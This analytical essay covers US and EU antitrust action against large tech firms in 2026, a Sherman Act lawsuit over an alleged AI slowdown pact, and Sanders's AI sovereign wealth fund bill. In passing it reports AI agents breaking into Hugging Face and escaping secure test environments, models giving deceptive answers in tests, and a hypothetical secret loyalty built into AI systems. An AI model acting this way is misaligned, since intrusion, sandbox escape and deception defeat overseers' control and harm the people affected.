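Barry Lynn, who founded the modern anti-monopoly movement, and Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer who now runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, discussed the Google rulings in October 2026 (Hendrix 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). Lynn blamed the judges for not ordering a breakup. He thought their own findings should have led them to order one, but that they were alone, surrounded by opinion Google had helped to shape, and "chickened out".

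Kshirsagar blamed the government's poor preparation. Enforcers had concentrated on proving that Google broke the law and had not recruited enough engineers to show how a court could split it up. When Google said that separating its advertising systems would be nearly impossible, nobody explained convincingly why it was wrong. He noted that Google advertises how good Gemini is at rewriting software, which ought to make the separation easier.

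Lynn then agreed with most of this. He thought that Jonathan Kanter's team would have argued the remedies better than Trump's "chaotic" Justice Department.

The opinions give Kshirsagar a good deal of support. Mehta wrote that "there can be no remedy absent a factual basis to support it", and he turned down several requests because the evidence was thin. Brinkema complained that there was no buyer. But better engineers would not have answered Mehta's point that Google had not used Chrome to break the law, or Brinkema's view that breakups are the wrong remedy for tying. Those were legal judgements, and here Lynn's argument has some merit. Mehta cited a Supreme Court rule that, once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour. He applied that rule to the details of the contracts and the shared data, but not to the sale of Chrome.

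Kshirsagar's advice is more useful for anyone who hopes to break up an AI company. The government would need to know before the trial how to divide the models, data centres and staff, and who could run each part.

### Whether the lawsuits deterred mergers

Lynn also said that the lawsuits had constrained Google and kept it from a series of disruptive takeovers. If so, the cases achieved much more than the remedies suggest, but this deterrent effect is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose mergers they decided not to attempt.

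The cases did not stop Google from pursuing its largest purchase. In March 2025, after losing the search case and while awaiting a ruling in the advertising case, it agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion. The Justice Department allowed the deal that November.

The big companies seem to have become warier of buying AI start-ups outright. Instead, they have hired the start-ups' leaders and licensed their technology, leaving the start-ups legally independent. In 2024 Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, hiring most of its staff, and Amazon made a similar one with Adept. Google paid about $2.7 billion that year to license Character.AI's models and rehire its founders, and in 2025 it made a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf for $2.4 billion.

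Fear of merger control and a wish to move quickly are both plausible reasons for these deals. If fear was the cause, it changed the form of the deals more than it stopped talent and technology from moving to the largest companies. Manufacturers in the 1890s merged partly because courts had condemned their price agreements, and AI companies may have made agreements instead of merging to avoid legal limits on mergers.

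### Five years against six months

The Justice Department sued Google over search on 20 October 2020. Mehta ruled against the company 45 months after the complaint, decided on the remedies after 58 months and entered the final judgment after 61. The government and the technical committee then had another six months to draft a licence for the shared data. In October 2026, six years after the case began, Google was telling the court that enforcers wanted measures beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

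Open-weight AI models trail the leading models in hacking by about six months, and a 61-month lawsuit lasts about ten times as long. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, the best models at the end of such a case could complete tasks more than 2,000 times as long as the best models could at the start. A developer with a dangerous lead would have used or lost that lead long before the judgment.

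The other cases have also been slow. Google's advertising case took 43 months from complaint to remedy, the FTC lost to Meta 59 months after filing its complaint, and Amazon's trial is scheduled to start 42 months after the complaint.

A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before the case ends. After a court found Google liable, it loosened some contracts, including its agreement to put Gemini on Samsung phones. But three years after the FTC sued Amazon, sellers say its fees and policies have become worse (Knox 2026, *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*). Sellers have an interest in saying so, but their complaints do not suggest that the lawsuit has made Amazon more cautious.

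Speed also matters less in the parts of the industry that change slowly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the largest cloud companies when the search case began and still are. If a court took five years to separate cloud computing from AI models, the same companies would probably still be the largest when it finished. Merger control is also quicker, since companies planning a large deal must notify the government and usually wait at least 30 days before completing it. Slowness is therefore a strong objection to using monopoly lawsuits against a runaway AI developer, but a weaker one to using antitrust law on its suppliers.

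### Political pressure on the enforcers

Courts were not the only obstacle. Since 2025, the people who decide which cases to bring have come under unusual political pressure.

The clearest example is the Justice Department's January 2025 lawsuit to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, its competitor in computer networking, for $14 billion. Hewlett Packard Enterprise hired lobbyists with ties to President Trump, and in June the department settled days before the trial, on terms that let the merger go ahead. In July the department dismissed two senior antitrust officials who had opposed the settlement. One of them, Roger Alford, then said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had overridden the Antitrust Division's judgement. The department denied this and defended the settlement on its merits. Gail Slater, who headed the division, left in February 2026 after months of conflict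 with her superiors.

A month later, the department settled its case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, during the trial. Many of the states that had sued alongside the department refused to settle, and in April a jury found in their favor.

Trump also weakened the FTC's independence. By law, no more than three of its five commissioners may come from one party. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners. Commissioners who can be fired for displeasing the president are less likely to sue his friends or to drop a case against his enemies.

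Yet the cases against the largest platforms mostly survived. Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump to settle the Meta case. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he offered $450 million and later around $1 billion, but the FTC wanted at least $18 billion and went to trial. In September 2025, days after Mehta declined to break up Google, Trump congratulated its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on a "very good day" at a White House dinner (MLex 2025). Google's parent company had just gained about $230 billion in market value. But five months later Trump's Justice Department appealed for a tougher remedy (Bloomberg Law 2026, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*), and the FTC has since sued Amazon again.

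Lobbying therefore seems to have affected settlements and appointments more than the big platform cases. This may be partly because states had joined most of those cases and could continue them alone, as they did against Live Nation. The pressure is still a serious problem for the anti-monopoly programme. A president who can decide which companies to sue can use the threat of a lawsuit to win favours from AI developers, including access to their best models. Giving strong antitrust powers to an agency loyal to the president could then help concentrate power in the White House.

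### Europe's rules set in advance

In December 2020, eight weeks after the US government sued Google, the European Commission proposed a different method, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets a size threshold, such as a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission therefore does not have to prove a monopoly or define a market in court.

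The duties took effect in March 2024 for the first six gatekeepers, among them Google's parent company, Meta, Amazon and Apple. Google had to offer search data to competitors on fair terms, show Android users a choice of search engines, and stop favouring its own services in its results. Mehta refused to order either of the last two. Both applied in Europe 21 months before he entered his judgment, even though the EU had to write a new law first.

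Enforcement has been quicker too. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users pay if they did not want it to combine their data. Each decision took 13 months. The fines were small for companies of that size, and the Commission can demand up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. The Commission may have been cautious because Trump had threatened to retaliate against European penalties on American companies.

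The DMA, which the EU finished before ChatGPT came out, has no category for AI models. Its list of services includes search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, so the rules reach AI mainly where a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service. In January 2026 the Commission began two sets of proceedings to specify what Google must do for AI competitors. One concerned giving them the same access to Android's features as Gemini has. The other concerned search data, including whether chatbot companies were entitled to it. These questions resemble the ones Mehta had just considered in a remedies hearing, but the Commission gave itself only six months to answer them.

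The DMA covers cloud computing, but at first no cloud service qualified as a gatekeeper. The thresholds are based on user numbers, and a bank that runs all its systems on Amazon's computers may count as one customer however many people depend on it. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers anyway, and aimed to finish them within a year. It also began to study whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. Those duties could make it easier for customers to switch providers, but they would not bring about the separation Narechania and Sitaraman want between cloud companies and the AI developers they invest in.

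## May AI companies agree to slow down?

The lawsuits against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple accuse the companies of avoiding or suppressing competition for profit. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under the Sherman Act. They instead accused the companies of agreeing to slow down AI development, after the companies' leaders had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast to be safe. If the subscribers are right, a law meant to restrain powerful companies also bars them from agreeing to slow down.

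### From a staff petition to a lawsuit

The proposal came partly from the companies' own staff. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI if it began to advance beyond human control. They also admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his researchers had helped shape the petition.

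On 12 September, Dario Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had changed his mind about slowing down AI. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

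Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei knew the second step was legally risky. He wanted the US government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

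Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all responded favourably that day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. It adds that a day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

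The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They argue that a subscription is worth less if the product improves more slowly, and they want an injunction and three times their losses for a nationwide class of customers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who sounds at least as frightened of AI as Amodei, warned that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

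### How the government responded

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

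On 29 September Trump nonetheless brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

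By October, the companies were reportedly asking Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), a much bigger request than a narrow waiver for conversations. That month the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their business from competitors.

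*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff that would protect AI companies when they share information about threats.

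### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so the subscribers have to prove that one existed, but it need not be a signed contract. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1939, the manager of a Texas cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. The distributors complied. The Court held that this was enough to establish an agreement, even without proof that they had discussed it, because each knew that the others had received the same request.

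Similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. If one developer pauses because its model failed a test, and another then pauses because it fears a similar failure, each has made its own decision. Since 2007 the US Supreme Court has required complaints to allege facts that point to an agreement, not just to parallel conduct.

The Buist complaint follows the pattern of the cinema case. According to Stan, the subscribers treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other leaders' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is one of their weaker points, because a company can ask whether a plan is legal without carrying it out.

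The Texas letter named a price, but Amodei's proposal set no limit on capability that the others could simply accept, and Altman endorsed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements". It is hard to tell what any of them had committed to by the end of that day. Lehane's remark is more useful to the subscribers, because companies can agree on a lot in several weeks of private work. But they may have spent those weeks on security or testing.

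The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn do not prove that the two companies were keeping a bargain, though they could look that way. OpenAI had already paused in August, before Amodei wrote his essay, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's September pause followed another escape by its agents from a secure testing environment.

The subscribers sued only six days after the essay, so they will struggle to show that they had already lost money. They can still ask for an injunction if they show a threat of harm.

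The FTC would have an easier task than the subscribers, because it can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it reached a settlement with Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. The FTC alleged that Valassis's chief executive had used a conference call with investors to tell a competitor how the two companies could end a price war. Amodei also addressed his competitors in public, though he asked for the government's permission.

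### Why safety is a difficult defence

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Courts skip these steps for the few kinds of agreement they condemn outright.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are among the few kinds that courts condemn outright. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court might still weigh the pause's effects on competition under the rule of reason, because the Supreme Court reserves outright condemnation for types of agreement that judges know well, and no court has judged one like this. In 1984 the Court applied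 the rule of reason even to a limit on televised college football games, because teams have to agree on some things to have a league at all, but it still struck the limit down. AI companies do not need one another to build a model, so they would have a harder time than the colleges did.

Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a justification for limiting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that stopped engineers from competing on price for a client's work. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so anyone who thought it too dangerous for a particular industry had to persuade Congress.

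Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer. The two cases differ mainly in scale, so a judge would have to decide whether a large enough danger can change the rule.

Companies would do better to argue that cooperation on safety makes competition work. Customers want an AI agent that stays within its instructions, but they cannot easily test one themselves. If every developer used the same test, customers could compare the results and choose the safer product. The Court left some room for this kind of argument in 1978. The argument would support shared tests but not a cap on capability, because a cap takes the choice away from customers.

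### Why companies may lobby together

The companies have a much stronger legal position when they ask the government to slow everyone down. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a joint publicity campaign by railways seeking laws that would hurt lorry companies. It held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint efforts to influence government, even if the aim is to damage a competitor. Citizens have a right to petition their government, and officials need to hear what people want. The subscribers accept this and say they do not mind the AI companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

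That protection would not cover a joint slowdown meant to put pressure on Congress. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted a new law, but their refusal was still an agreement to withhold their services. AI companies that agreed to stop training until Congress acted would probably be treated the same way.

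This rule lets companies ask openly for safety laws, but it has a drawback for anti-monopolists because it also protects the joint lobbying that large companies use to win favours.

### Research, testing and a cap

**Sharing safety research** is usually lawful. A company that publishes its findings has made no agreement. If two companies privately share findings on how agents escape from test environments, the benefit is clear and customers lose very little. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of companies sharing information about cyber threats.

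Conversations between developers become riskier when they turn to products. Suppose one developer tells another that its next model keeps giving deceptive answers in tests and will be three months late. The second developer learns something about safety, but also that it need not hurry. Research cooperation can even hide a slowdown. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share research on pollution controls to delay fitting them to cars. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

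**A common testing standard** has wide support among AI developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Courts generally allow competitors to adopt a shared standard if the process is open and fair.

Companies can still abuse that process. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing for wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later rejected the argument that this was protected lobbying. AI developers could do something similar with less effort by writing a safety test that costs $30 million to run, which OpenAI could easily afford but which might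 put a start-up out of business.

The legal risk also rises if companies promise to act on the results. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure, stop work on similar models, and resume once the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failure still keeps another company's product off the market.

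**A joint cap on capability** carries the most legal risk of the three. Suppose four leading companies agree not to train a model above a certain capability level before 2028. If each would otherwise have spent $10 billion on a better model just to keep its customers, the cap saves them $40 billion in total, while their customers pay the same price and get no improvement. Judges distrust this kind of agreement because companies have a reason to want it even when better models would pose no danger.

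A cap would need firm promises, inspections and a penalty for cheating. Otherwise each company could gain by breaking the cap, as a team can in the race model. But a price-fixing cartel needs the same things, and Felstead points out that they would help a plaintiff prove the agreement. The companies could reduce the legal risk by making the cap vaguer, but then it would do less for safety.

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The agreement was illegal because it held back a technology, even though it did not fix prices. EU law has an exception for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. AI companies could present evidence about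 safety under this exception, but they would also have to explain how slowing a technology promotes progress in it.

### Routes short of an exemption

Companies that want to cooperate have several options between taking the risk and asking Congress for an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. They give different amounts of protection:

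| Route | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from customers and states |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | The department says whether it now intends to sue | None |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC gives its view, which it can withdraw | None |
| Registered research venture or standard-setting body | The rule of reason applies | Plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses |
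| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence for what the agreement covers | The same defence |

Companies can request a business review letter by describing what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The reply can come quickly. Early in the Covid pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about joint public health work within seven days. But the letter would not stop a case like *Buist*, or one by a state attorney general. A later administration could also take a different position, as one did with U.S. Steel after Roosevelt had raised no objection to its purchase of a competitor in 1907.

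Registering as a research venture or standard-setting body gives companies only limited antitrust protection. The lower damages for a standard-setting body apply to the body itself, not to the companies taking part, and registration as a research venture does not cover agreements about when members may release their other products.

Government-run talks also protect companies less than one might expect. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies argued that federal officials had known about the plan and accepted it, but the Court held that only approval given in the way Congress had specified would protect them. AI companies that agreed on a cap at the White House, even with the president present, would have the same problem.

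The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one law that provides for such approval. It lets the president sponsor agreements between companies for national defence, under the supervision of the attorney general and the FTC. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. However, Congress wrote it mainly to increase production, so officials could probably use it more easily for joint defence against cyberattacks than for a slowdown.

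Agency guidelines could help with the less risky kinds of cooperation. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants the new guidelines to specify when a court should judge a joint pause under the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter plainly beneficial cooperation.

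Executives may fear prison more than damages, since the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest agreements to limit output as crimes. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made 50 million subscriptions, each costing $20 a month, worth 5 per cent less for a year. The loss would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion once tripled as antitrust damages. Anthropic took in more than nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026.

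### Whether the exemption is a ruse

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. They therefore accept that the companies may need to talk, but disagree with Amodei about whether the companies need protection from antitrust law to do so.

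Suspicion of an agreed slowdown is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that preserves every company's relative position benefits the leader most. An antitrust exemption broad enough to cover any agreement described as a safety measure could also cover much ordinary collusion.

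Amodei's later proposals fit this theory less well. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies could advance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company that only wanted protection from competition and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for these terms. Amodei also kept asking for regulation after Trump had rejected it, although the industry was still under public pressure. This evidence doesn't show that an exemption would be safe, because companies with worse motives could use it too.

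Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though the Chamber is the country's best-known business lobby. The Chamber asked them in November whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. The most common answer was no, but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred regulation in advance because developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to keep AI safe. At least one would consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

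One panellist warned that if courts began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social aims too. Neo-Brandeisians cannot comfortably use this argument, because they have often criticised antitrust law for being too narrow. If they want judges to consider democracy, they have to explain why judges should ignore a possible catastrophe. They could answer by appealing to Khan's preference for plain rules, since the rule that the largest companies may not jointly limit what they produce is one of the plainest in antitrust law.

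### A check on the companies or an obstacle to safety

Antitrust law did limit the companies in one respect, because they could not agree on the pace of AI among themselves without legal risk. They needed someone else's consent, and by November Amodei was asking Congress for a law. The Sherman Act only partly explains his request, since he had wanted the government involved from the start.

Antitrust law probably also stood in the way of a safety measure, since lawyers would advise against a firm, verified cap more strongly than any other form of cooperation. But there is no sign that the companies agreed on a cap and then dropped it on legal advice, and they faced other obstacles too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, asked every developer to pause for six months, and none did. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others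 would follow. An exemption would let companies make promises to each other, but they would still need a way to check those promises, and they would still face a president who wanted them to press ahead.

Research and testing were affected much less, because the companies could do most of that work under existing law. Each company could also slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

The Sherman Act makes it risky for the leading developers to slow down together, but any of them can speed up alone without asking anybody.

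## Who would hold the power taken from AI companies?

Members of Congress drafted several bills in 2026 that would require AI developers to get someone else's consent. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of every large AI company and vote the shares. He also wants to ban superintelligence. Other lawmakers want a federal agency to decide which models companies may release. These proposals would all take power from the companies, but they would give it to different people, some much easier to restrain than others.

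### Half the shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would make AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own stock. Each would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury without payment, so an investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. If the company later issued more shares, for example to reward its staff, it would owe the government an equal number.

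The tax would fall on any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anthropic takes in that much in little more than a day at its third-quarter 2026 rate. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) presents the bill as a way to take control from "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs", but the threshold would catch many smaller companies too. A start-up with sales of $199 million would have a reason not to grow. But because the tax covers chips and data centres as well as models, power could not simply pass to an untaxed part of the supply chain.

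The bill would also give the FTC 90 days to make each company separate its AI business from everything else, with no shared directors or joint ventures between the two. Google would have to split Gemini from its advertising business. But chips, data centres and models all count as AI business, so the new AI company could keep all three. Narechania and Sitaraman want to separate cloud computing from models instead. The 90-day deadline also looks far too short, given that Judge Brinkema thought separating Google's advertising software alone would be very complex.

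Companies would have to give the fund half of each class of shares, including any with extra votes, so a founder with 60 per cent of the votes would drop to 30. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needs a majority. In board elections the candidates with the most votes usually win, and some shareholders never vote, so the fund could normally choose every director. The bill requires it to take as many seats as its shares allow. Its directors could put the fund's goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. A company that underpaid the tax would owe extra stock, calculated as if the rate were 60 per cent, which could give the fund a majority.

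### Who would cast the votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists, with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would supply the other three. Five seats would be for people with a background in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, could own no AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards.

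The minority leaders would get no list of their own, although Sanders's office describes the names as "bipartisan". For the five specialist seats, the majority leader or Speaker would have to consult a senior member of the other party, but could ignore the advice. A party that held the White House and both chambers would therefore control every stage of the appointments. The bill does not stagger the terms, so one president could fill all seven seats within months.

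Sanders tried to protect the commissioners by letting the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June, eleven days after he introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same rule for the FTC's commissioners by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

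The ruling applies to bodies that use executive power, a term the Court did not fully define. Sanders could argue that a commission voting shares is an investor rather than a regulator, or that it resembles the Federal Reserve, whose governors the Court protected on the same day. But the commission would sit inside a government department and use its votes to pursue goals Congress had set. A court could easily decide that this is executive power.

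If the president could fire commissioners, he could put pressure on them just by letting them know it. Four of the seven could come from his party, and the bill requires only a simple majority. Those four could choose the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic and every other large developer. The directors could choose the chief executives, who could tell engineers to build a secret loyalty into their AI systems. Forethought's researchers expect rival companies to expose such plots, but these rivals would all have the same dominant shareholder.

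Congress could make it much harder for a president to gain this power. The Congressional Research Service points out that lawmakers can still require a supermajority vote. If the commission needed five votes to act, the president's party could not act alone. Separate trustees for each company might help more, because a president would have to win over each group.

Every three months, the commission would also have to publish how it voted. Its directors would see much more, since directors can normally ask about anything a company is doing, including unreleased models, which the public would learn little about. The bill requires an annual report on what "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company has done there. But another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so as drafted the report might cover nobody.

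### Whether the fund could slow AI down

Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow it down". His bill might not provide that ability, because it forbids the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. Making OpenAI and Anthropic pause for the same three months would probably break this rule. The commission could make one of them pause, but the other could keep going.

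Sanders presumably included the rule against coordination to answer an objection. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns in *An End to AI Competition* that one owner with people on every board could lead the whole industry to act together. It doubts that anybody could enforce the rule when all the fund's directors have the same goals. It compares the arrangement to the interlocking directorates that the Clayton Act forbids, in which one person is a director of two competitors. The comparison is imperfect, since the fund could send a different person to each company and the act does not stop an investor from owning shares in competitors. But Brandeis made much the same complaint about bankers who sat on many boards, and a neo-Brandeisian should find it awkward that Sanders would give the government a similar position.

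Other critics accuse Sanders of seeking power for the state. David Harsanyi made this charge before the bill appeared, in the Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*. The American Action Forum expects officials to use the shares for political ends and suppliers to start asking who has the best relationship with the White House. It cites the government's existing stakes in private companies but gives no case of an official abusing one.

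Sanders replies that somebody already has this power. He told the Associated Press that his plan was a major step away from "giving unilateral and total power to a handful of multi-billionaires". Voters can remove a president but not those billionaires, and the commission would publish its votes. This is a good argument for some kind of public control, but a weaker one for this commission, because control over AI is now split among several rival companies and the bill would bring them all under one shareholder.

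### The $7 trillion and the $1,000

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which means he values the companies at $14 trillion in total. An annual payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people, so the arithmetic behind his promise of more than $1,000 is correct. But the cheques would use up nearly all of the payout, and he also wants it to pay for health care, education and housing.

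The estimate assumes that the companies would keep their value after the tax. If investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit and the companies lost 30 per cent of their value, the payment would fall to about $720. Sanders says the public could not lose, because the government would get the shares free. But existing shareholders would lose half of their stake in the companies, and many Americans hold shares through their pensions.

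The payment is also less certain than the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* suggests. The summary describes an annual dividend that the fund "would pay out", but the bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less its running costs, so Congress would have to vote for the money. The bill's findings cite Alaska's oil fund, whose annual payment fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

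Another problem is where the cash would come from. In Munis (2026), *Make AI work for ordinary people*, a report on the bill's launch, Sanders had no real answer when it came to OpenAI and Anthropic being unprofitable. "We will see what happens," he said. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would get the same amount per share. Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, would have to pay about $48 billion a year, or roughly 70 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

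The fund could sell shares instead, though the bill does not require it to. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its holding and its votes would halve in about 14 years, so the commission would have to choose between sending out cheques and keeping control.

Large dividends would make it politically harder to restrict the companies. The commission is supposed to protect public safety, but every 1 per cent fall in the companies' value would cost the fund $70 billion. A president who delayed a dangerous model would have to explain to voters why their cheques were shrinking. Hadshar worries about governments that depend on AI revenue, and this bill would make households depend on it too.

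### The stakes the Trump administration wants

President Trump has also said he is interested in owning part of the AI companies, an arrangement he said "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". According to Quartz, the administration held talks about stakes in leading developers after Sam Altman suggested the idea in 2025. Altman met Sanders in June 2026 and told him the public should have some equity, but not 50 per cent.

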